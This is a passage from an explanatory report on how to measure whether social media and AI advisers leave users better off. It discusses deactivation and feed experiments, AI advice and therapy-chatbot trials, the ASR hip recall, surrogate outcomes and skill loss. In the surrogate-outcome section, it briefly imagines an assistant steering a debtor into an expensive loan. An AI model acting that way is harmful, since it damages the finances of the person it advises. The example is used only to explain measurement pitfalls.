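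A much larger study before the 2020 presidential election found smaller effects. Business Today's *Switch off, feel better* (2026) reports that academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks, while the control groups did so for only the first week. Allcott, Stroud, Tucker and their co-authors (2025) found that, compared with the control groups, people who stayed off Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and people who stayed off Instagram improved by 0.041.

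Because the comparison group also took a one-week break, the study measured the effect of five more weeks away. If the first week had a lasting benefit, the full effect of leaving would be larger. The estimate could also be too high, because participants knew whether they had left, and people who expect a break to do them good may report that it did. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, although the researchers treat that finding as exploratory.

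### Products that people wish nobody used

In both studies, participants left while most of their friends stayed. Comparing people who leave with people who stay can't reveal a harm that a platform does to everyone, including those who don't use it. If all your classmates arrange their social lives on an app, you may be worse off without it, even if everyone would be happier had it never existed.

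Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested for this among American college students, with real money at stake, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. According to an early brief on the research, reposted under the same title, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if others in their network stayed. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

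These amounts are enough to place three situations on one scale, with a world where nobody in the network uses the platform set at zero:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| The student and the others use it | −$28 | −$10 |
| The others use it and the student doesn't | −$87 | −$57 |

The last row is calculated by subtracting the payment for leaving by oneself (−28 − 59 = −87). It is approximate, because people tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. But it shows how an ordinary experiment could miss the harm. If researchers compared students who use TikTok with students they had randomly chosen to leave, TikTok would appear to be worth $59 to each user, even though each user is $28 worse off than in a world without it. The $59 figure is correct for a student deciding whether to delete the app, but a university deciding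 whether to discourage it needs the $28 figure.

Students without accounts gave similar answers. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, they would have paid $67 to have others leave TikTok and $39 for Instagram. The early brief estimates that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform exists.

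The amounts, including the −$28, are students' predictions of what they would gain or lose. The students had little experience of life without TikTok, and nobody removed the app from a whole university to see whether its students became happier. The deactivation studies suggest that such predictions can be wrong, since people valued Facebook less after a month away from it. College students may also feel more pressure than older adults to use the apps their friends use.

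If the same thing happens with an AI adviser, a report comparing its users with non-users would show a benefit even though nobody is better off than before. If every job applicant uses AI to write a better letter, for example, any one of them would be at a disadvantage without it, but there are no more jobs than before and everyone has to pay for the AI. Comparing whole towns with and without the adviser could reveal this. Debt advice is less likely to have this problem, because one person can usually pay off a credit card without making it harder for anyone else.

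### Changing what the feed shows

Recent experiments that changed people's feeds while those people kept using the platform have found much less benefit to users than critics of engagement ranking might have expected.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one in the summer of 2023. About seven weeks later, 4,965 users completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased people's engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations, but switching in either direction did not significantly affect their well-being.

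The study also found that turning the algorithm off doesn't undo the effects of turning it on. Some people began following new accounts while they had the algorithmic feed, and they kept following them after it was gone. A person who stops using a product therefore differs from someone who never started. This limits what any deactivation study can show, including one on AI assistants.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings that outside researchers had designed to reduce political hostility. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension for Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 presidential election, the extension applied one of the rankings to each person's feeds, except in a control group, whose feeds it left alone. Some rankings moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage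 down. Another added news from reputable sources.

Hostility between the parties fell slightly, which may be good for the country, but the researchers found no effect on users' own well-being. People with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of two rankings, one that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The extension worked only on computers, while most people read social media on their phones, so changing the whole feed might have had larger effects.

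A smaller experiment with a similar extension found that hiding rude and abusive posts made people feel worse. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid such posts from some of their 664 participants for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control groups, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect, so gaps in the feed can't explain the increase. People who no longer saw the abusive posts also felt lonelier. The researchers suggest that many of those posts came from friends or political allies, and that hiding them cut users off from what people around them were talking about.

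The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The harm from hiding these posts would be surprisingly large, exceeding the 0.09 benefit of leaving Facebook, and the 95% confidence interval for the harm runs from about 0.05 to 0.25. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being across their five rankings, though the ranking aimed at abusive posts moved them down the feed instead of hiding them. If the result holds up, an auditor who inspected the two feeds would almost certainly have preferred the one that made users feel worse.

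### Who can run these experiments?

Companies run far more experiments than they publish. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis says that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests every day and exclude a holdout group from all of them to measure the tests' combined longer-term effect. Collis and colleagues wanted an experiment that switched ads on and off at random for years, and found that Facebook's existing holdout effectively provided one.

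The Bing and Google results are public because Microsoft and Google allowed their staff to publish them. Both results make the company look thoughtful, and any firm would be happy to announce Google's conclusion that fewer ads are better for everyone. A company would be much less likely to publish a test showing that a profitable feature made users miserable. The published experiments are therefore a poor guide to what companies have found overall.

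Outside researchers can get around this by working with the company, as the 2020 election study did with Meta. That gave the study more than 35,000 participants and reliable control over who was using the platform, but it is possible only when the company agrees. Researchers can also use settings that the platform already offers. X users could choose between two feeds, so Gauthier and colleagues paid participants to stay on one and needed no help from the company. Among participants whose settings the researchers could observe, 89% complied.

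Browser extensions allow more ambitious changes, but they are expensive and most potential participants drop out. In *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team reported that more than 250,000 people had started its screening survey, about 15,000 had installed the extension and only about 7,000 had become participants, at a cost of $60 to $65 each. People willing to let an extension change their feed may also differ from those who aren't, so the results may not apply to everyone.

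The European Union's Digital Services Act can also help, because it lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. But data on what users did under a single version of a product still has all the problems of selection bias. Researchers would learn much more from the company's own randomized tests, though even those would include only the outcomes the company chose to record.

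Unlike with social media, outsiders can pay to use many of the models that AI advisers run on, build their own chatbot, and randomly assign people to it, as Bean and colleagues did with medical questions. This is enough to study a single conversation, but it can't reproduce an assistant that has stored details of someone's finances for two years. For now, only the company that runs such an assistant can randomly change it for the people who already depend on it.

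## What do trials of AI advisers show so far?

Trials so far show that AI advice often changes what people do, but give little evidence that it leaves them better off. In the largest trial of personal advice, most people acted on what an AI told them, yet a few weeks later they felt no better than people who had talked to an AI about their hobbies. Some mental health chatbots have reduced depression over a few weeks, but usually in comparison with people who had very little help. In a trial with small businesses in Kenya, businesses that were already strong did better with AI advice, while weak ones did worse.

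### Personal problems and hobbies

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied what happens after people ask an AI for personal advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the trial, with 2,302 UK residents and GPT-4o. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered some questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to 20-minute conversations. Most discussed their problem with the AI, while a control group talked to it about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to report how they were feeling and whether they had followed any advice.

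The August 2026 version covers 6,474 people and adds two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. According to the Japanese news report *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下, 2026), between 74.6% and 79.3% of people who had discussed a personal problem said they had acted on the advice, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt worse than the hobby group, but by the follow-up the difference had disappeared and both groups had returned to their starting levels.

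*AIに人生相談した結果？* (ぱふぅ家のホームページ, 2026), another Japanese summary, reports that the result was the same for all three models. Gemini 3 Pro is far more capable than GPT-4o, so a more capable model doesn't seem to be enough to give a single conversation long-term benefits.

This trial's estimate is fairly precise, whereas the Penda trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. In the first version, the difference in well-being at follow-up was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). The score combines ten questionnaires, and one unit on such a score is usually about one standard deviation. If that holds here, even the top of the interval is less than half the benefit people got from leaving Facebook for four weeks.

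However, the researchers' baseline was a friendly chat with an AI, so the trial shows only what discussing a personal problem adds to that. It can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Both groups returned to their starting level, which suggests that neither conversation had a lasting effect, but people who never talked to an AI might have felt better or worse over the same period.

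General well-being may also be the wrong measure of the benefit of some advice. Someone who retrains as an electrician on an AI's advice may feel more tired after three weeks but be much better paid after three years. One short conversation is also very different from months of using an assistant that knows your history.

The hobby group also shows how easily a firm could mislead people with the same data. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, people who followed the advice had gained 0.11 more in well-being by the follow-up than people who didn't, which a firm could advertise as proof that its advice works. In the hobby group, the same gap was larger, at 0.17. People chose for themselves whether to follow the advice, and Luettgau and colleagues suggest that those who did may simply have been readier to change their lives. Participants may also have told the researchers what they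 thought the researchers wanted to hear, since nobody checked whether they had followed the advice.

The comparison matters just as much for harm. In the first version, roughly 6% to 8% of participants crossed the questionnaires' threshold for depression or anxiety between the first session and the follow-up. The rates were very similar in every group, including the one that talked about hobbies. Without a control group, they would look like evidence that AI advice makes some people ill.

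The researchers used a second AI system to block harmful replies before anyone saw them, so these results don't establish that ordinary chatbots are safe. In the 2026 version, this filter flagged 0.33% of replies, and without it, 73 participants might have read at least one flagged reply. Participants followed advice with serious consequences more than 65% of the time, so an adviser without such a filter could do real damage.

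### Advisers that know the user

In the first version of the Institute's trial, giving the AI people's personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also improved their well-being at follow-up by 0.05 compared with people whose AI lacked them, though not compared with the hobby group. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), looked at personalisation over a longer period. In it, 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships.

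The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three advisers. One remembered the earlier conversations, one had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had completed beforehand, and one had no personal information.

People felt closer to the AI as the days went by and considered it more competent and useful, but these changes were just as large without personalisation. Personalisation didn't make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance, or to regret what they had shared.

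After the first session, people with either personalised adviser were less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. The adviser with a memory had no stored information yet, so memory can't have caused this. Akbulut and colleagues note that both personalised advisers had extra instructions on how to tailor their replies, which may explain the difference. Comparisons between two versions of a product can mislead in this way, because the versions may differ in more than the feature they are named for.

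The most worrying result is that, after five days, people who had used the adviser with a memory or the one with no personal information were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than at the start. Those whose adviser had the questionnaire summary didn't show the same fall with friends and experts. This difference is good evidence that the adviser's design matters, at least for comfort with asking experts, where the difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. But everyone in the study used AI, so we can't tell whether AI caused the fall. Spending five days thinking about difficult relationships might make people warier of asking others for help even if they wrote in a diary instead of using AI.

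The study also measured participants' attitudes rather than what happened in their lives. It didn't record whether they had repaired a relationship or stopped asking friends for advice.

### Two weeks without AI

Taking AI away from people who already use it supplies the missing comparison, as the Facebook experiments did for social media. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users, run between May and July 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

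Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations ($p = 0.03$), enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt more supported. They spent about as much time working as the one-day group, and the researchers found no significant effect on their mood or broader psychological well-being.

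Few participants had been using ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking AI for practical help replaces small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe. Only 7.7% of the written comments from people who had given up AI directly support this explanation. In those comments, people described turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

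The number of outcomes makes the loneliness result less certain than its $p$-value suggests. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test three independent outcomes at the 5% level, they have a 14% chance ($1-0.95^3$) of finding at least one "significant" effect. The Benjamini–Hochberg method corrects for this by ranking the $p$-values from smallest to largest and adjusting each one:

$$Q_i=p_i\times\frac{\text{number of tests}}{\text{rank of } p_i}.$$

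Zhao and colleagues applied this correction to the social outcomes, and the increases in support and in-person contact remained statistically significant ($Q = 0.037$ for both). They didn't apply it to the main loneliness result, because they had registered loneliness in advance as a separate hypothesis. That choice is defensible, but if they had corrected for the three main outcomes they present together (loneliness, mood and psychological well-being), the unrounded $p$-value for loneliness would have risen from 0.028 to about 0.084, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

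Other results support the finding. Two weeks after the break ended, the people who had taken it were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, and this difference remained significant after correction ($Q = 0.047$). Several related outcomes moved in the same direction. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The researchers had planned for enough people to detect an effect of 0.3, three times as large as the one they found, and small effects that only just reach significance tend to be overestimates.

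By the end of the two weeks, 74% of the one-day group remained, compared with 86% of the two-week group. The money may explain this, since people were paid $80 for completing two weeks without AI and less than $6 for one day. Drop-out could bias the result if loneliness was falling more among the people who left than among those who stayed. However, to account for the whole effect, the extra people who left would have had to improve by about 0.6 standard deviations more than average, which seems unlikely. The researchers also got similar results when they adjusted for drop-out.

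People's reports of their own behaviour were less reliable. At the later follow-up, those who had taken the long break reported much less AI use than the other group. ChatGPT records shared by some participants showed no significant difference between the groups. These records came from fewer people and covered only ChatGPT, so they don't prove the reports wrong. But the Institute's figures on how many people followed advice are based entirely on self-reports.

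The trial measured one possible harm of using AI and few of its benefits. It recorded how long people worked but not how well, and it didn't follow their finances or health. Participants also had to agree to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded people who depended on it too much to accept. The trial therefore doesn't show that the average user would be better off without ChatGPT.

### Chatbots for depression and anxiety

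The most encouraging results come from chatbots designed for mental health. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot built to provide therapy. According to *The Digital Mirror*, a review of generative AI in mental health, the trial compared a month of treatment with a waiting list among 210 people who had problems such as depression and anxiety. Among people with depression, average scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group after four weeks and by 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The gap was about the same four weeks later.

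More than 40% of the improvement in the Therabot group would probably have happened anyway, because people tend to join such trials when they feel particularly bad. The remaining benefit of 3.5 points is large for a month's treatment.

But a waiting list doesn't control for the benefit of receiving attention or expecting a treatment to work. It could even exaggerate the chatbot's benefit, if people promised a chatbot put off looking for other help. The trial is good evidence that using Therabot was better than waiting for it, but it doesn't establish that Therabot was better than a human therapist, a self-help book or ChatGPT.

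Other trials have used more demanding baselines. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed 14 studies of chatbots that teach people to recognise and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Depression consistently fell in the short term, but the results for anxiety were mixed. In the first of these trials, depression fell by about 0.44 standard deviations more among students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks than among students who received only information about depression. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the two groups.

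*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a trial that compared two versions of Woebot, one with generative AI and one that followed fixed rules. It included 160 people and lasted two weeks, with no follow-up. Comparing against the rule-based version isolates what generative AI adds, but the trial would show no effect if both versions helped equally.

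A trial can include more than one baseline. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, or a group that only filled in questionnaires (*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*). A therapy chatbot's advantage over ChatGPT is likely to be smaller than its advantage over questionnaires alone, and so harder to detect.

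Detecting a 1-point advantage takes nine times as many participants as detecting a 3-point one, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Small trials are therefore much more likely to detect a benefit when the baseline is weak, which gives a company with a limited budget a reason to choose a waiting list as the comparison.

Most of these trials also ended within weeks. A year-long trial with new and expectant mothers found no reduction in anxiety or depression. That is a reason to be cautious about the short trials, but it doesn't show that the benefits of chatbots fade, because its participants also differed from those in the short trials.

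### Averages that hide opposite effects

A trial can find no average effect either because the advice made no difference or because it helped some people and harmed others. In the best-known example, Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly assigned 640 small business owners in Kenya to receive either a standard business guide or an AI assistant on WhatsApp. The assistant used GPT-4, so the trial is now mostly of historical interest as a test of AI.

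The researchers detected no average effect on revenue and profits over about five months. But businesses that were doing well at the start did about 15% better with the assistant, while those that were doing badly did about 8% worse. The figures in an earlier draft were 20% and 10%. One likely reason for the difference is that an AI's suggestions vary in quality, and owners need judgement, skills and money to choose the good ones and carry them out.

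If a share $s$ of the businesses are strong, the average effect in percentage points is

$$15s-8(1-s)=23s-8.$$

With equal numbers of strong and weak businesses, the average is a gain of 3.5%, which is hard to distinguish from zero when small firms' incomes vary so much. If 35% of the businesses are strong, the average is almost exactly zero. A company whose assistant attracted more successful businesses each year would therefore appear to be giving better advice, even if the advice hadn't changed and struggling owners were still losing as much as before.

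A trial too small to detect an average effect can still detect a difference in effect between two halves of its sample if that difference is large enough. Here the average effect is 3.5 points and the difference is 23. With two equal groups, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the average, but measured in standard errors, the difference is still more than three times as large.

Researchers can also find false differences this way if they divide people by age, sex, income and many other characteristics and report whichever split shows the largest difference. An outcome report should therefore name the groups in advance. For debt advice, sensible choices would include people already in arrears and people who struggle to read a loan agreement, because both could lose a lot by misapplying the advice.

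Harm to an unexpected group may still show up in the spread of results. If advice helps some people and hurts others, the group that received it should have more large improvements and more large declines than the control group. In the AI Security Institute's trial, the share of people whose symptoms worsened was similar in every group. This is some evidence that the trial's average effect of roughly zero didn't come from large gains and losses cancelling out, though it can't rule out harm to a small number of people.

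### Advice on household spending

Opposite effects can also arise from what people believe when they ask for advice. The four-group trial by Gorodnichenko and Heil varied both people's inflation expectations and whether they talked to an AI. If $E$ is the inflation a person expects, relative to the average, and $A$ is 1 for people who talked to the AI and 0 for others, a simple model of their spending is

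$$\text{spending}=a+bE+cA+d(E\times A).$$

Here $b$ is how strongly expectations affect spending without the AI, and $d$ is how much the conversation changes that. Suppose people without the AI plan to spend 1% more for every extra point of inflation they expect, and the conversation removes this link. Someone who expects 3 points more than average would plan to spend 3% less after talking to the AI, and someone who expects 3 points less than average would plan to spend 3% more. The average effect could be zero even though the AI had changed both people's plans.

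The figures in that example are invented, but the real conversations changed the link between expectations and spending. They had little effect on people's understanding of economics or their uncertainty about inflation. Gorodnichenko and Heil conclude that people may know what will happen to prices without knowing what to do about it, and that advice can provide that missing knowledge.

It is unclear whether the AI filled the gap well. It generally recommended cutting back, which is probably good advice for someone with growing debts and poor advice for someone who will soon need a new boiler and could buy it before the price rises. The trial's spending data show what people did with the advice, but they can't show who was glad of it a year later. Baldinger also found changes in real financial behaviour, but without random assignment.

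### The trials side by side

The table includes the Penda trial and the experiment by Bean and colleagues because their baselines are closer to what people would otherwise have had.

| Trial | People | Baseline | Last measurement | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues, 2026 version | 6,474 | AI chat about hobbies | 2–3 weeks | More people acted on advice, with no lasting gain in well-being |
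| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | The same kind of adviser without personal information | 5 days | Few differences, some in attitudes to advice |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | One day without AI instead of 14 | 2 weeks after the break | Slightly less loneliness without AI |
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 | Waiting list | 8 weeks | Larger fall in symptoms with the chatbot |
| Otis and colleagues | 640 | Business guide | About 5 months | No clear average effect, with gains for strong businesses and losses for weak ones |
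| Gorodnichenko and Heil | About 4,000 | No AI conversation | Immediate for plans, later for spending | Expectations affected spending differently |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 | People's usual sources | Immediate | No better choice of medical service |
| Penda trial | 9,691 patients | Clinicians without the tool | 14 days | No significant difference in treatment failure |

Otis and colleagues tested GPT-4, which was released in 2023. The Penda trial and Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024. The newest model in the AI Security Institute's trial was Gemini 3 Pro. Current models are far more capable than those from 2023 and 2024, so the older results may not apply to the advisers people use today.

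## How can late or rare harms be counted?

Counting harms that are late or rare requires following users until the late ones appear and following enough users to catch the rare ones. Registries of hip implants show that long follow-up can work, although about 93,000 people had received one faulty model before its maker recalled it. The largest AI firms have enough users to detect very rare harms, but they often replace an AI model before anyone can measure its long-term effects. Early measurements are available sooner, but they sometimes give a badly wrong estimate of those effects.

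### The ASR hip

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, made the Articular Surface Replacement (ASR), an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. One version capped the top of the thigh bone (resurfacing), and the other replaced it. According to *Living with a recalled implant*, about 93,000 people received an ASR between July 2003 and August 2010.

American regulators cleared the replacement version through the 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and usually doesn't have to run a trial in patients. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg noted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013 that the ASR had reached American patients without such a trial. The clearance was in effect a process audit, because it compared the hip's design with earlier designs and didn't examine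 how people fared with it.

Joint registries supplied the missing evidence by counting revisions, the operations in which a surgeon removes or replaces a failed implant. *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement* explains that Australia's registry captures almost every hip operation in the country because it checks hospitals' reports against separate health department data. In 2007 the registry reported that the resurfacing version of the ASR had more than twice the revision rate of all other resurfacing implants combined. *What is happening with hip replacement?* reports that the registry identified both versions of the ASR as outliers in 2008 and 2009. DePuy withdrew them from Australia at the end of 2009, after more than 5,500 Australians had received one.

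Elsewhere, the response took longer. DePuy warned doctors in March 2010 that more patients than expected needed revisions, according to *Recall of medical devices*, a notice from Singapore's health regulator. DePuy recalled the implants worldwide that August, after the registry for England and Wales produced new figures. Healio (2010) reported that surgeons had revised about 12% of ASR resurfacing implants and 13% of ASR replacement implants within five years. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* cites Australian five-year revision rates of 10.9% for ASR resurfacings and 4% for other resurfacing implants.

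The registries revealed a fault that was not found during approval. But the Australian warning came about four years after the hip went on sale, and the worldwide recall took another three. Nearly half of the delay was therefore in acting on the evidence, which better measurement would not have shortened. DePuy's recall guide, quoted in a Parliament of Australia inquiry report, described the British rates as out of line with data the company had previously received.

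### How many people a study needs

A rough formula for the number of people a study needs in each group is

$$n=\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2},$$

where $p$ is the average of the two rates and $d$ is the difference between them. This is a simpler version of the formula applied earlier to the Penda trials. With the Australian rates of 10.9% and 4%, the answer is about 230 people per group. Australia had 1,167 resurfacing ASRs, so the registry had plenty of patients. It had to wait because many of the faulty hips took years to fail.

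With rare harms, the shortage is usually of people. A trial may not see a single case, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each user has a probability $p$ of suffering some harm, the chance that all $n$ users escape it is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}.$$

If a rare harm affects each user independently with probability $p$, the chance that none of $n$ users suffers it falls to 5% when $np$ is almost exactly 3. So if nobody in a group of $n$ users suffers the harm, the true rate could still be as high as $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

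If 6,000 people use an AI adviser in a trial and none of them suffers a particular serious harm, the true rate could still be 1 in 2,000. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter on AI and work. A harm at that rate would affect more than 500,000 of them.

Most serious harms also happen to people who have never used an AI adviser, so a study has to show that the adviser makes them more frequent. If the adviser doubles the rate of a rare harm, the number of people needed in each group is about 24 divided by the baseline rate. That is enough to expect about 24 cases in the comparison group and 48 among the adviser's users.

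| Difference to detect | People per group | Who could run the study |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9% against 4.0% (ASR resurfacings) | 230 | A few hospitals |
| 2.0% against 1.5% (treatment failures at Penda) | 11,000 | A large clinic chain, a bank or a well-funded research team |
| 2 in 1,000 against 1 in 1,000 | 24,000 | Researchers working with a platform or a national registry |
| 2 in 100,000 against 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | One of the largest AI firms or a national health system |

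A firm with a billion users could withhold a feature from 2.4 million of them, about one in 400. But it couldn't tell from its own logs which users went bankrupt or were hospitalized. Health systems and credit agencies have those records but don't know who used the adviser. For the rarest harms, someone would have to link those records to the firm's logs, which would raise problems of consent.

### When early measurements mislead

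A publisher who can't wait for the real outcome may use a surrogate outcome, which is an early measurement that stands in for it. The best-known warning about surrogates is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the United States in 1987. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so many doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths.

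The CAST researchers first gave the drugs to patients and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to continue with a drug or switch to a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 people on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The surrogate had improved in every randomized patient, yet the drugs more than doubled the death rate, probably by triggering other, fatal disturbances in heart rhythm.

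*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two ways a surrogate can fail. One, as in CAST, is that a treatment may affect the long-term outcome by a route the surrogate doesn't capture. For example, an assistant might persuade the woman with two credit cards to take out an expensive loan. She would stop missing payments at once, but a year later she would owe more.

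A surrogate can also fail when a third factor influences both the early measurement and the later outcome. Organised people, for example, may be more likely both to check their bank balance every week and to owe less a year later. An assistant that reminds everyone to check their balance would then improve the surrogate without reducing anybody's debt.

Pain was an unreliable sign that an ASR hip implant was failing. Wear between the implant's metal surfaces released tiny particles into patients' blood, and blood tests later showed that a hip might be failing even in someone who felt no pain, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*. A survey of how patients felt would have missed those cases.

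### The surrogate index

Combining many early measurements makes it less likely that an important effect will escape all of them. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed a method for this called the surrogate index. For a debt adviser, it would work like this:

1. Find older data that include people's characteristics $X$, early measurements $S$ and eventual outcome $Y$. These might be the credit records of people who had debt problems three years ago.
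2. Use those data to predict the outcome from the rest. The prediction, $\mu(S,X)=E[Y\mid S,X]$, is the surrogate index.
3. Run a new randomized trial of the adviser for two months, and calculate the index for each participant.
4. Subtract the comparison group's average index from the adviser group's. The result estimates the adviser's effect on the outcome after a year.

Suppose the older data show that a person's debt after a year is on average £500 plus 0.9 times their debt at two months, plus £400 for each payment missed by then. In the new trial, the adviser's users owe an average of £5,600 after two months and have missed an average of 0.5 payments. The comparison group owes £5,800 and has missed 0.8. The index predicts average debts of £5,740 and £6,040 after a year, so the estimated effect is £300 less debt per person. This estimate is available ten months before the one-year debts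 can be measured.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's assumptions. Assignment in the new trial must be random, or as good as random once researchers account for people's characteristics. The link between early measurements and later debt must be the same in the old and new data, which it may not be if interest rates have since doubled. The crucial assumption, called surrogacy, is that whether someone used the adviser doesn't help predict her later debt once we know her early measurements and characteristics. This assumption fails if the adviser also steers people into loans whose charges add £500 after the two months are up. Its true effect would then be to increase debt by £200, but the index would show a decrease.

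Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California that had nine years of employment records. They found that a year and a half of data would have been enough to estimate its effect on employment over all nine years. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports similar success with discounts for subscribers to the *Boston Globe*. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue the newspaper actually earned after 18 months. Using early revenue alone to choose who should get a discount did no detectably better than the newspaper's existing policy.

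The surrogate index has a more mixed record when a company has to approve or reject each change. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared conclusions based on the index with two-month results at Netflix. The two agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time, but always answering "no effect" would have matched the two-month results about 79% of the time, because most of those results were not significant. Of the changes that would have been approved using the index, 79% also passed on the two-month results, but the index missed about a third of all the changes that passed on those results. It is a useful filter, but too unreliable to settle whether one adviser is good for its users, especially over a year or more.

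Companies also use cruder methods. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", in which analysts estimate the long-run effect on a measure from the short-run effect on the same measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. This would have been dangerously misleading in CAST, where the early and late effects were opposite.

### Loss of skill

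Good early results can hide a gradual loss of skill, because people may do better work with AI while becoming worse at doing it alone. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. During maths practice sessions, some classes used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, others used a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems, and those with the tutor version did 127% better. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutor version scored about the same as it.

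A company that measured only the practice sessions would have reported that both versions succeeded. The exam results suggest that the harm came from how the ordinary chatbot helped, since the tutor version, which used the same model but withheld answers, did no detectable harm. But the tutor version's large advantage in practice produced no advantage in the exam.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* reports randomized experiments with software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average.

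The evidence on experienced professionals is less clear. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 Polish doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and whose hospitals had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

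The study is weaker evidence that AI tools can quickly erode human abilities than Scientific American suggests, because it was a before-and-after comparison with no group of doctors who never had the AI. The total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have done worse because they were busier. A fall of six percentage points is still worrying enough to justify a randomized trial.

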